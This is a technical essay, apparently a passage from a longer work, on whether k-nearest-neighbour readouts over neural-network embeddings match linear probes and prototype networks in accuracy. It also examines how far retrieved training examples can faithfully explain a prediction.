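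In many dimensions that number can be enormous. If Li and colleagues' 55,000 digits, embedded in 40 dimensions, were spread evenly through a cube, a smaller cube containing one point on average would have sides 76% as long as the whole cube's, compared with 0.4% in two dimensions. The "nearest" neighbour in 40 dimensions would therefore typically be most of the way across the space. Real embeddings are much less spread out because encoders concentrate them in clusters or near surfaces of far fewer dimensions. This is why kNN works at all, but one has to measure how well it works on a given encoder.

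### Encoders trained without labels

Many current image encoders learn from pictures without labels, and the choice of training task has a large effect on the kNN readout. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained encoders with two such tasks. A *masked autoencoder* hides three quarters of an image and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels, which rewards any embedding from which one can rebuild them. DINOv3, a method from Meta, trains a network to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself on different crops of the same picture, which rewards similar embeddings for similar content.

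The researchers trained both kinds on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on 50,000 more. ViT-L and ViT-H are the large and huge sizes of the vision transformer, a standard architecture.

| Encoder | kNN (%) | Linear probe (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, ViT-L | 82.17 | 83.40 | 1.23 |
| Masked autoencoder, ViT-L | 31.40 | 60.28 | 28.88 |
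| Masked autoencoder, ViT-H | 36.59 | 66.25 | 29.66 |

The two readouts in this table received different features. A vision transformer computes one vector for each image patch and another, the class token, for the whole image. The kNN search used only the class token, while the linear probe also used the average of the patch vectors, which gave it twice as many numbers. Some of the gap may reflect information that the kNN readout never had. The kNN readout also weighted each neighbour's vote in proportion to $\exp(s/0.07)$, where s is the cosine similarity, so a neighbour with a similarity of 0.8 counts about four times as much as one with 0.7.

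Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the compute needed for training by starting with a four-layer network and growing it by copying some of its layers. Their results also show that linear and kNN accuracy are only loosely connected in masked autoencoders. One growth strategy raised the ViT-H encoder's linear accuracy from 66.25% to 68.05% but lowered its kNN accuracy from 36.59% to 34.60%. Another lowered the ViT-L encoder's linear accuracy from 60.28% to 59.59% but raised its kNN accuracy from 31.40% to 32.21%. Anyone who picks an encoder by its linear accuracy could easily pick the wrong one for a nearest-neighbour search.

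*Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) tests whether irrelevant coordinates with a wide spread hurt kNN, as in the two-point example. The patch vectors of a masked autoencoder did reasonably well with a linear probe but badly with kNN, and the researchers suspected a few coordinates with very high variance. They deleted the ten coordinates with the highest variance and repeated a segmentation task in which a readout labels the regions of an image after seeing only a few labelled examples. The kNN score rose from 0.058 to 0.170, and the linear probe did no worse. Deleting more coordinates eventually hurt both readouts. So these ten coordinates had dominated the distances while holding nothing that the linear probe needed. The size of the effect may differ for tasks that classify whole images, but I would expect the same mechanism there.

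Rescaling the coordinates is gentler than deleting them. In another segmentation test, *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) reports that standardising the features significantly improved the scores of encoders trained to reconstruct pixels and had little effect on most others. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates. *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) added a whitening step to several encoders. For BYOL, a training method related to DINOv3's, kNN accuracy rose by more than 3% and linear accuracy by more than 1%. The larger gain for kNN fits the argument above, since a linear head can compensate for bad scaling on its own. Some recent evaluations now standardise routinely, and *Masked Swingers* (2026) does so before every kNN search. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues only scaled each embedding to length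 1, so their figures may understate the accuracy kNN could reach with a masked autoencoder.

### Few labels and poorly separated classes

Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026), in *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*, made a broader comparison in which both readouts received the same image-level vector. They tested 14 frozen encoders on five collections of satellite and aerial photographs, with classes such as forest, airport and tennis court. In each collection, they used 10% of the images as labelled training data and the other 90% for testing, and averaged the results over six random splits.

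The linear probe was more accurate than kNN in all 70 combinations of encoder and collection. The smallest gap was 1.7 points, for the RemoteCLIP encoder on the PatternNet collection (97.1% for kNN, 98.8% for the probe). The largest was 39.7 points, for a masked autoencoder on the UC Merced collection (47.5% for kNN, 87.2% for the probe).

The UC Merced figures exaggerate the problem because, with 10% of the labels, that collection has only ten training images per class, and Agrawal and colleagues set k to 20. Even a perfect search would return ten images of the right class and ten of other classes. Without UC Merced, the largest gap is still 28.3 points. The comparison also favours the linear probe because the researchers standardised the features for the probe but only scaled them to length 1 for kNN.

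Averaged over the five collections, the gap between linear and kNN accuracy was 22.9 points for the larger masked autoencoder, 5.5 for the larger DINOv3 encoder and 4.2 for RemoteCLIP. The masked autoencoder's gap was large even though both readouts used its class token, so the difference in features can't be the main reason for its poor kNN result on ImageNet. The larger masked autoencoder also had lower kNN accuracy than the smaller one on every collection, by 1.4 to 10.1 points, although its linear accuracy was 0.4 to 3.6 points higher.

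DINOv3's 5.5-point gap is much wider than the 1.23-point gap on ImageNet. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Agrawal and colleagues used a different DINOv3 encoder, trained on far more images. Still, the smaller case bank is a likely cause of the wider gap. It held between 210 and 3,150 images here, against 1.28 million on ImageNet, and with so few stored examples, the nearest ones are often not very close to the query.

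Agrawal and colleagues found that one number predicts kNN accuracy well. For each image, let a be the average distance to other images of its own class, and let b be the average distance to the images of the nearest other class. The image's *silhouette score* is:

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

An image's silhouette score is close to 1 when the image lies much nearer to its own class than to any other, and negative when another class is nearer. An encoder's score is the average over images. On four of the five collections, ranking the 14 encoders by silhouette score gave almost the same order as ranking them by kNN accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 (1 would mean identical rankings). On the fifth, EuroSAT, the correlation was 0.68.

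Agrawal and colleagues point out that this agreement is unsurprising, because both measures depend on which images are close in cosine distance. The score is useful mainly because one can compute it from the small labelled training set without running any test. It predicts kNN accuracy, though, and the researchers did not examine whether it predicts the *loss* from giving up the linear probe. They do give silhouette scores for four encoders on the RESISC45 collection, and there the loss shrinks as the score rises:

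| Encoder | Silhouette score | kNN (%) | Linear probe (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RemoteCLIP | 0.23 | 90.3 | 93.0 | 2.7 |
| DINOv3, ViT-L | 0.17 | 87.0 | 92.1 | 5.1 |
| CLIP | 0.13 | 85.4 | 91.3 | 5.9 |
| DINOv3-SAT | 0.03 | 59.6 | 79.7 | 20.1 |

CLIP learned to match web images with their captions, RemoteCLIP is CLIP trained further on captioned satellite images, and DINOv3-SAT is a version of DINOv3 trained on satellite images. The pattern is what one would expect, because a linear head has few nearest-neighbour errors to correct when the classes form separate clusters, but four encoders are too few to establish a rule.

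The accuracy of a kNN readout also depends on which of the encoder's vectors it uses. For DINOv3-SAT on UC Merced, replacing the class token with the average of the patch vectors raised kNN accuracy from 43.2% to 60.5%. The same change raised the ordinary DINOv3 encoder's accuracy by only one point. The other vectors that an encoder already computes are therefore worth trying before giving up on a kNN readout.

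### Encoders trained with labels

Older results with supervised encoders look much better for kNN. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) compared the two readouts on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Both readouts used the same 2,048 features, and kNN took a majority vote of 20 neighbours.

| Test images | ResNet-50's linear head (%) | kNN (%) |
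|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.77 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 85.83 | 85.46 |
| Art and cartoons (ImageNet-R) | 36.17 | 36.18 |
| Sketches | 24.09 | 24.72 |
| Images altered to fool classifiers (DAmageNet) | 5.93 | 7.59 |
| Images with an adversarial patch | 55.04 | 59.30 |

On ordinary test images, kNN lost 1.36 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet and 0.37 on birds, or about 21 of 5,794 bird photographs. Training with class labels tends to draw the embeddings of each class together (the extreme form is called neural collapse), so a test image's neighbours usually share its class.

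The last four rows give results for images unlike those in the training set. Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that kNN is consistently better on such images seems too strong, because kNN only ties on art and cartoons and leads by just 0.63 points on sketches. Its clearest lead, 4.26 points, is on images with a patch that the researchers designed to make ResNet-50 label everything a toaster. The patch targeted the linear head's output, so it is unsurprising that it worked less well on a different readout. An attacker who knew about the kNN readout could design a patch against it instead.

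Accuracy depended far more on the encoder than on the readout. The bird result of 85.46% used an encoder pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs. With an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, kNN accuracy on the same birds was 54.72%.

### Training the encoder and the neighbours together

If kNN suffers because it can't weight coordinates, one can give it trainable weights. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, did this in a model called NN-kNN. Each stored case c has a radius $b_c$, a weight $v_c$ and a weight $u_{cj}$ for each coordinate j. With $\delta_j(q,c)$ for the difference between the query q and the case in coordinate j, the activation of the case and the score of class m are:

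$$a_c = \sigma^*\Big(b_c - \sum_j u_{cj}\,\delta_j(q,c)\Big), \qquad \text{score}_m = \sum_{c:\,y_c = m} v_c\, a_c$$

The function σ* is a smooth step that is close to 1 for a case identical to the query and close to 0 for a case beyond its radius. The radius replaces k, so a query far from every stored case activates almost none of them. Because the whole formula is smooth, training can adjust the weights, radii and encoder together.

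An artificial dataset shows the benefit of the coordinate weights. Each point has two coordinates. The classes alternate in stripes along one coordinate, and the other is irrelevant. Ye and colleagues report that plain kNN does poorly on this dataset. NN-kNN, which can learn to ignore the irrelevant coordinate, reached 98.2% accuracy in its best configuration, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary neural network.

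They also tested the model on small photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and film reviews with five or two grades of sentiment (SST-5 and SST-2):

| Model | CIFAR-10 (%) | SVHN (%) | SST-5 (%) | SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 68.9 | 87.5 | 37.6 | 77.6 |
| Its frozen encoder with plain kNN | 64.7 | 86.9 | 35.2 | 78.2 |
| Its frozen encoder with NN-kNN | 58.5 | 75.0 | 36.3 | 78.5 |
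| Encoder and NN-kNN trained together | 68.8 | 86.7 | 36.8 | 76.3 |

On CIFAR-10, plain kNN lost 4.2 points, and joint training recovered nearly all of them. Joint training made less difference elsewhere, and on SST-2 it was the worst of the four. Adding trainable weights to a frozen image encoder did 6 to 12 points worse than plain kNN. Ye and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to NN-kNN comparing each query with a sample of only 500 cases, whereas plain kNN used all of them.

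These figures need some caution because Ye and colleagues trained every model until its accuracy on the *test* set had not improved for 40 rounds. This can inflate every model's accuracy, possibly by different amounts. They explain that some datasets are too small to spare a validation set, which is reasonable for one with 150 examples but not for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The image encoder was also very weak. According to *DINOv3* (2025), a linear probe on the largest DINOv3 encoder gets 99.6% on CIFAR-10, so joint training would have almost nothing to recover there.

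The moment at which training stops can matter for the readout as well. Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026), in *GraphNNK*, trained a network to classify graphs, using a standard dataset of chemical compounds, and then replaced its linear head with a weighted form of kNN. Their method takes the 50 nearest training examples and looks for non-negative weights θ that best rebuild the query from them:

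$$\min_{\theta \ge 0} \Big\|\phi(x) - \sum_i \theta_i\, \phi(x_i)\Big\|^2$$

Here φ maps each embedding into the space in which the method measures similarity. The weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are the neighbours' shares of the vote. A neighbour that nearly duplicates another adds little to the reconstruction and usually gets a weight of zero, whereas in plain kNN ten near-copies would get ten votes.

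In the example from Bolević and colleagues, weighted neighbours raised accuracy from 77.86% to 82.73% with the version of the network that had done best on validation data. With the version from the end of training, they generally did worse than the linear head. The researchers conclude that their method is sensitive to the quality of the embedding. One dataset is weak evidence for that, but it is easy and worthwhile to test each saved version of an encoder with the readout that will actually be used.

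### Nearest neighbours against part prototypes

Because kNN would replace learned prototypes here, the relevant baseline is a prototype network rather than the usual linear head on the embedding. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares kNN with a range of part-prototype networks descended from ProtoPNet, all using a ResNet-50, on birds, 196 car models and 120 dog breeds. PCNN itself re-ranks a classifier's most probable classes, but its tables are also a convenient comparison of the older methods.

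Several of the prototype figures in those tables come from other papers, so the networks may not have been well tuned. Moffett, Willard and colleagues report in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that prototype networks are highly sensitive to their training settings. They ran an automated search over settings such as the learning rate and the weights of the cluster and separation terms, and tried both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. The table compares their ProtoPNet results, from *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, with the figures in *PCNN*.

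| Classifier on ResNet-50 | Birds (%) | Cars (%) | Dogs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN with cosine similarity | 85.46 | 87.48 | 85.56 |
| ProtoPNet, as quoted in *PCNN* | 81.10 | 85.31 | 76.40 |
| PIPNet | 82.00 | 86.50 | – |
| ProtoTree | 82.20 | 86.60 | – |
| ProtoPool | 85.50 | 88.90 | – |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 86.40 | – | 82.20 |
| TesNet | 86.50 | – | 82.40 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 86.60 | – | 84.00 |
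| MGProto | – | – | 85.40 |
| ProtoKNN | 87.00 | 90.20 | – |
| ProtoPNet with Euclidean distance, tuned by Moffett and colleagues | 84.5 | – | 83.5 |
| ProtoPNet with cosine similarity, tuned by Moffett and colleagues | 86.5 | – | 84.7 |

In *PCNN*'s figures, kNN beats the original ProtoPNet by 4.4 points on birds and 9.2 on dogs, and it beats every prototype network on dogs. Most of its lead over ProtoPNet disappears when ProtoPNet is tuned. The tuned version with cosine similarity is one point ahead of kNN on birds and 0.9 points behind on dogs. Even with the original Euclidean distance, tuned ProtoPNet comes within about two points of kNN or does better on both datasets. The kNN readout might also improve with tuning, since *PCNN* took k = 20 from earlier work and did no comparable tuning.

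The last two rows omit Cars because a fair comparison isn't possible. The original dataset is no longer available, so Moffett and colleagues used a copy with known labelling errors. On that copy, their tuned ProtoPNet reached only 77.9% with cosine similarity.

Unlike Tang and colleagues' experiment, these comparisons vary the encoder as well as the readout. Each prototype network trained its own encoder, starting from a pretrained ResNet-50, while kNN searched the embeddings of an ordinary classifier. The figures suggest that kNN on an ordinary encoder is about as accurate as a well-tuned prototype network. They don't show how accuracy would change if one kept TesNet's encoder, say, and replaced its prototypes with the training set.

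Moffett and colleagues' analysis of their embeddings gives some reason to expect that replacing prototypes with nearest training examples would work better with cosine similarity than with Euclidean distance. Early in training, prototypes in the cosine networks were at least about as close to images of their own class as to images of other classes, while those in the Euclidean networks were usually closer to the wrong classes. The Euclidean networks also had lower final accuracy and concentrated more of their variance in a few directions. Unlike the masked autoencoder's ten coordinates, these directions held most of the information about the class, so high variance in a few directions is not harmful in itself.

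A learned similarity can give higher accuracy than cosine, but not reliably. *PCNN* trains a second network to judge whether two images belong to the same class and uses its output to choose the neighbours. Accuracy rose by 1.42 points on both birds and cars but fell by 3.23 points on dogs. A person can also no longer reduce the similarity to an angle between two vectors, because it is the output of another neural network.

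All the figures in the table depend on an encoder that is now old. With a linear probe, the largest DINOv3 encoder scores 92.4% on the birds and 95.0% on the cars, well above every method listed. Changing the encoder is likely to affect accuracy much more than choosing between prototypes and neighbours.

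## In what sense a training example explains a prediction

Where a kNN readout matches the accuracy of the readout it replaces, the main reason to prefer it is that it can name the training examples behind a prediction. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, use a kNN readout for this purpose and define what it provides. An *example attribution* gives every training example a weight, such that the weighted sum of the labels equals the prediction:

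$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x)\, y_i$$

A readout that averages the labels of k neighbours gives these weights exactly, as 1/k for each neighbour and 0 for every other training example. For a majority vote, $y_i$ becomes 1 if example i belongs to a given class and 0 otherwise, and the sum is that class's share of the vote.

The definition is weak on its own because it sets only one equation for N unknown weights. If a prediction is 0.7875, a weight of 0.7875 on any one example labelled 1, and zero on the rest, gives the right sum. The kNN weights are more meaningful because the readout uses them to compute the prediction.

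Some linear heads have an exact attribution too. If one trains the head by least squares with a penalty λ on large weights, its prediction for an embedding z is:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[z^\top (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} z_i\big]\, y_i$$

Here the rows of Z are the training embeddings, and the expression in square brackets is the weight of example i. Almost every training example gets a nonzero weight, and some weights are negative. This attribution is as exact as the kNN readout's, but with thousands of training examples it is too long for a person to read. The kNN readout has the advantage of a short attribution.

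### Deleting one neighbour

Suppose a model like the one Tang and colleagues built finds ten neighbours for a new recording. From most to least similar, their labels are 1, 1, 1, 7/8, 7/8, 7/8, 6/8, 6/8, 5/8 and 1/8. The prediction is their mean:

$$\frac{8+8+8+7+7+7+6+6+5+1}{80} = \frac{63}{80} = 0.7875$$

The tenth neighbour looks out of place, since only one of eight physicians saw a discharge in it. If one deletes it from the case bank, the eleventh most similar recording takes its place. If that recording has a label of 7/8, the prediction rises to 69/80, or 0.8625. In general, deleting neighbour i changes the prediction by:

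$$\frac{y_{k+1} - y_i}{k}$$

A neighbour's weight therefore differs from the effect of deleting it. All ten neighbours have a weight of 0.1. Deleting one labelled 1 lowers the prediction by 0.0125, while deleting one labelled 7/8 changes nothing, because its replacement has the same label. The neighbour labelled 1/8 adds the least to the sum, but deleting it changes the prediction the most.

Single deletions can also mislead. If the case bank holds many similar recordings with the same label, deleting any one of them has no effect, though it would be wrong to conclude that none of them mattered. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, handles this by measuring what an example adds to smaller case banks as well. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, define it for a training set D as:

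$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

The utility ν(S) is the number of votes for the correct label, divided by k, when the case bank holds only the examples in S. For most models this calculation is hopeless, because there are $2^N$ possible sets and each requires a newly trained model. Jia and colleagues proved that unweighted kNN has a shortcut. One sorts the examples from nearest to farthest and works backwards from the farthest, with y as the correct label:

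$$s_N = \frac{\mathbf{1}[y_N = y]}{N}, \qquad s_i = s_{i+1} + \frac{\mathbf{1}[y_i = y] - \mathbf{1}[y_{i+1} = y]}{k}\cdot\frac{\min(k,i)}{i}$$

The shortcut works because swapping example i for the next one in the ordering matters only if fewer than k nearer examples are present. The last factor is the probability of that. The whole calculation takes little longer than sorting. With four examples and k = 2, it gives:

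| Example, nearest first | Label correct? | kNN weight | Change in utility if deleted | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.417 |
| 2 | yes | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.417 |
| 3 | no | 0 | 0 | −0.083 |
| 4 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

The values add up to 1, the utility of the full case bank. Example 3 has a negative value because in some smaller banks it takes the place of example 4, which has the correct label. Example 4 took no part in the vote, but it gets a quarter of the credit.

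That quarter comes entirely from banks with at most one other example, where example 4 fills an empty place. Whether such small banks should count is debatable, and the values depend on the utility function. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (2023) proposes a different utility that gave better results on most datasets. The Shapley value also requires the correct label, so it measures how much an example helps the model predict correctly. Explaining a prediction whose correct label is unknown would require using the predicted label instead.

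### The argument for neighbours as explanations

The claim that a prediction's neighbours *are* its explanation rests on three premises:

1. The neighbours' votes determine the output.
2. Deleting a case shows how much it influenced the output.
3. The user sees the cases that determined the output.

The neighbours' votes determine the prediction in a kNN readout, but in a twin system a linear head makes the prediction and the neighbours only illustrate it. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) describes a twin system that fetches the 50 training images nearest to the input and searches them for the region that best matches an important region of the input. When a network labelled a zebra as a fence, the matched regions suggested that it had learned to associate blue backgrounds and grassy fields with fences. Kenny and colleagues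 point out that such a method never lowers the network's accuracy, but this is only because the retrieved images have no effect on the prediction.

*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the nearest-neighbour search in this arrangement as a kind of surrogate model. The surrogate can disagree with the model it is supposed to explain. Suppose a linear head labels a bird as a crow, but 14 of the bird's 20 nearest neighbours are ravens and only six are crows. The neighbours are then evidence for a different answer. Displaying only the six crows would hide this disagreement, which is probably the most useful thing the search found. A kNN readout would have answered "raven", which might be wrong, but the 14 ravens would be the reason for that answer.

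The two readouts disagree whenever one is right and the other wrong, so their disagreement rate is at least the difference between their published accuracies. On ImageNet, that difference is 1.36 percentage points for the ResNet-50 that Nguyen and colleagues tested, and almost 29 points for the smaller masked autoencoder of Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues. The actual disagreement rates are probably higher, since each readout is likely to get some images right that the other gets wrong.

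Retrieved examples may even have little to do with what the network learned. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) describes a test that ranks the training examples by similarity to an input, replaces the network's parameters with random ones, and ranks the examples again. For two of the similarity measures, the two rankings had a correlation above 0.7 on some datasets, so an untrained network would have produced much the same "explanation". Only the cosine similarity between loss gradients met the study's minimal requirements. In a kNN readout, a bad similarity measure would make the predictions poor, but the neighbours would still be the true reason for them.

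### What deletion leaves in place

Deleting a case from the bank shows exactly what its vote contributed to the prediction. But most systems, including Tang and colleagues', also train the encoder on the cases in the bank. Deleting the recording with the label 1/8 does not remove its effect on the encoder's parameters or on the positions of the other embeddings. That effect may have helped determine which ten recordings are nearest.

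Removing an example's influence completely requires retraining the encoder without it. Each run takes five hours, so doing this for every one of Tang and colleagues' training recordings would take one GPU about seven years. Comparing one model trained with the example to one trained without it may also be inconclusive, because retraining with a different random seed changes the predictions too.

An experiment by Feldman and Zhang, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), suggests that much of a training example's influence can come through the encoder. They scored each training image by how much more often a network predicts its given label when the image is in the training set than when it is not. A high score means that the network memorised the label. When they retrained a whole ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs, 18,099 images scored above 0.25.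 When they kept an encoder trained on all the images and retrained only a linear model on its embeddings, only 38 did. Most of the memorisation had therefore happened in the encoder. These figures don't transfer directly to kNN, because the readout was linear and the scores measure an image's effect on its own label, not on other inputs, although the linear models still showed 457 pairs in which a training image strongly affected a test image. The figures do make it likely that deleting an example from a case bank misses much of its influence.

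*Influence functions* are the standard way to estimate the effect of retraining without doing it. For a training example z and a query z′, and with L as the loss and θ* as the trained parameters, the estimate is:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(z', \theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*)$$

The two gradients describe how the losses on the query and on the training example z respond to small changes in the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse converts the gradient for z into an estimate of how far the parameters would move without z. A large positive value means that removing z would raise the loss on the query.

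The approximation works well for simple models. Koh and Liang, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), found that it closely matched actual retraining for a logistic regression on handwritten digits. It is much less reliable for deep networks. In one experiment in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test inputs, even though the comparison covered only the most influential training examples. Bae and colleagues argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that the estimates are accurate for a different quantity, roughly the effect of reducing an example's weight while keeping the network close to its current parameters and predictions.

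Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence functions against a known cause. They trained small language models on the full training data and again without any sentences that had a certain property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun like "himself". If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences were presumably responsible, and influence functions should rank them highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property.

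Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, explain why methods for estimating a training example's influence often disagree. Defining influence requires choosing which behaviour to measure, what to do to the training example, and how the model may respond. Using a model small enough that they could compute the effects exactly, they found that changing any one of these choices could substantially change how training examples rank by influence.

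One way to define a training example's influence is to delete it from the case bank, keep the encoder fixed and measure the change in the neighbours' average. This gives the exact effect on the average, but if the encoder also trained on the example, one shouldn't report the result as the example's influence on the whole model. A hospital that used a public encoder with a bank of its own recordings could remove a recording's influence entirely by deleting it, provided the encoder had never trained on those recordings.

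### Seeing only some of the voters

A display often has no room for all the neighbours. Tang and colleagues' main illustration shows the best two matches, although ten recordings vote. If labels lie between 0 and 1 and the m neighbours on display have labels that add up to T, the prediction could be anywhere in this range:

$$\frac{T}{k} \;\le\; \hat{y} \;\le\; \frac{T + k - m}{k}$$

In the example with ten neighbours, the first two have the label 1, so a person who sees only these knows that the prediction is between 0.2 and 1. They would have to see six neighbours to be sure of a yes at a threshold of 0.5, because the first five labels add up to only 4.75 and the first six to 5.625. If five of twenty neighbours are shown and all five have the label 1, the prediction can still be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. An easy improvement is to list the labels of all the neighbours, even if there is only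 room to show a few of the recordings.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, proposed two measures that make this problem precise. Let f(x) be the prediction for an input x and e(x) its explanation, and draw another input x′ from those that occur in practice:

$$\text{consistency} = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x') = e(x)\big)$$

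$$\text{sufficiency} = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\big)$$

Suppose a model labels a landscape as savannah and the explanation is "contains a zebra". The explanation is consistent if the model labels every image with that explanation as savannah. It is sufficient if the model labels every image containing a zebra as savannah, including those for which it gave another explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree".

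A kNN readout has a consistency of 1 if the explanation is the complete list of k neighbours and their labels, because inputs with the same neighbours get the same prediction. Its sufficiency is also 1 if "applies" means that x′ has those same k neighbours. Both can fall below 1 if the explanation lists only the first five of twenty neighbours, since two inputs may share those five and differ in the other fifteen. They can also fall below 1 if a linear head makes the prediction, since its decision boundary may pass between two inputs with identical neighbours.

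A perfect consistency score is fairly easy to achieve. In one experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues included a method that explains the classification of a film review by highlighting every word. Its consistency is 1 by definition, but it doesn't show which words mattered.

They also point out that a person cannot easily check that a case really is the nearest one without access to the whole set. A physician can see that two recordings look alike, but not whether any of the other 12,410 is closer. It would be easier to check a rule that a case applies to every input within a fixed distance of it, but this rule would not guarantee sufficiency, because an input within that distance may have closer neighbours with other labels.

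Testing the system from outside can't establish that the neighbours are genuine, because estimating consistency requires several inputs with the same explanation. For a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations, Dasgupta and colleagues needed 4,300 samples before the estimate reached 0.9, although the true value was 1. There are about 2 × 10³⁴ ways to choose ten recordings from 12,411. Most of these sets would never occur as neighbours, but two patients will still rarely share all ten. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that when every explanation in a sample is different, the sample may not be enough to distinguish a consistency of 1 from one of 0.5. Confidence that the neighbours are genuine therefore has to come from knowing how the system works, or from an auditor who can rerun the search on the actual case bank. Privacy rules may limit who can do that with medical records.

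### Unequal weights

Equal votes are a design choice, and many readouts let nearer examples count more. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, did this for tables of data such as medical or financial records. Their system, KernelICL, builds on TabICL, a network that takes a whole labelled table together with new rows and predicts the new labels without any training on that table. TabICL's readout is a small neural network. KernelICL replaces it with a weighted average:

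$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i w_i y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{K(h(x), h(x_i))}{\sum_j K(h(x), h(x_j))}$$

Here h is the encoder and K is a kernel, a function that measures similarity. The Gaussian kernel is $\exp(-\gamma\|h(x) - h(x_i)\|^2)$, where a larger γ concentrates the weight on nearby rows. The dot-product kernel is $\exp(\gamma\, h(x)\cdot h(x_i))$. A third kernel is 1 for the k nearest rows and 0 for the rest, which gives ordinary kNN.

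All three give exact example attributions, but not equally short ones. Miftachov and colleagues measure their length by *perplexity*:

$$\text{PPL}(w) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i \log w_i\Big)$$

For k equal weights this is exactly k. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 2.83, so they are spread slightly less widely than three equal votes. Relative perplexity divides the result by the number of training rows. The table gives averages over 55 datasets with two classes each:

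| Readout | Accuracy (%) | Relative perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 82.91 | – |
| Dot-product kernel | 82.88 | 28.81 |
| Gaussian kernel | 82.87 | 28.63 |
| kNN, k chosen for each dataset | 82.79 | 11.89 |
| kNN, k = 5 | 81.28 | 0.28 |

Replacing the neural network with a kernel lowered accuracy by at most 0.12 points, which is negligible. Miftachov and colleagues had trained the encoder further with the kernels in place, which probably helped. But the most accurate versions spread their weight over many rows. In a table with 10,000 training rows, a relative perplexity of 28.63% is equivalent to about 2,900 equal votes, and even the tuned kNN readout would use about 1,200, which is more than anyone will read through. With k = 5, a person can inspect every voter, but accuracy is 1.5 points lower than with the tuned version.

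The weights also don't show what made two rows similar. On a diabetes dataset, KernelICL's five nearest rows were closer to the patient in blood glucose and body mass index than the five found by a plain search on the raw columns, but further away in insulin and skin thickness. This is a sensible notion of similarity, because glucose and body mass index are the main risk factors, but Miftachov and colleagues had to analyse 154 patients to find the pattern. A doctor looking at one patient's five neighbours would see only that some columns match and others don't.

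Deletion works differently in KernelICL because the encoder reads the labelled table for each prediction. Removing a row can therefore change the embedding of every other row, even though the network's parameters stay the same. The weight $w_i$ doesn't include this effect, but one can measure it without retraining by running the network again on the shortened table. With a fixed γ, a run took about two seconds per dataset on average, so finding the full effect of deleting a row takes much less computation here than it does for Tang and colleagues' model.

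Unequal weights make Shapley values harder to compute because the total weight in the denominator changes with every subset. Jia and colleagues' exact method for weighted kNN takes time proportional to $N^k$, which is impractical even for k = 5. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) presents a much faster method. It rounds the weights to a limited number of levels and groups the subsets by total weight, so all subsets in a group share a denominator. With k = 5 and 100,000 training examples, a query takes 8.5 seconds. The method assumes that removing examples leaves the remaining distances unchanged. This holds for a case bank with a frozen encoder but not for KernelICL, where each subset of the table would produce new embeddings.

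## Whether similar embeddings look similar to people

A kNN readout can show which training examples decided a prediction, but not why they were nearest. Given a photograph of a blue car, it may retrieve ten other cars because they are blue, because they face the same way, or because their pixels share a pattern that people can't see. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that it is too simple to call kNN interpretable just because it points to training examples. When each example has hundreds or thousands of features, a person can't tell which features mattered.

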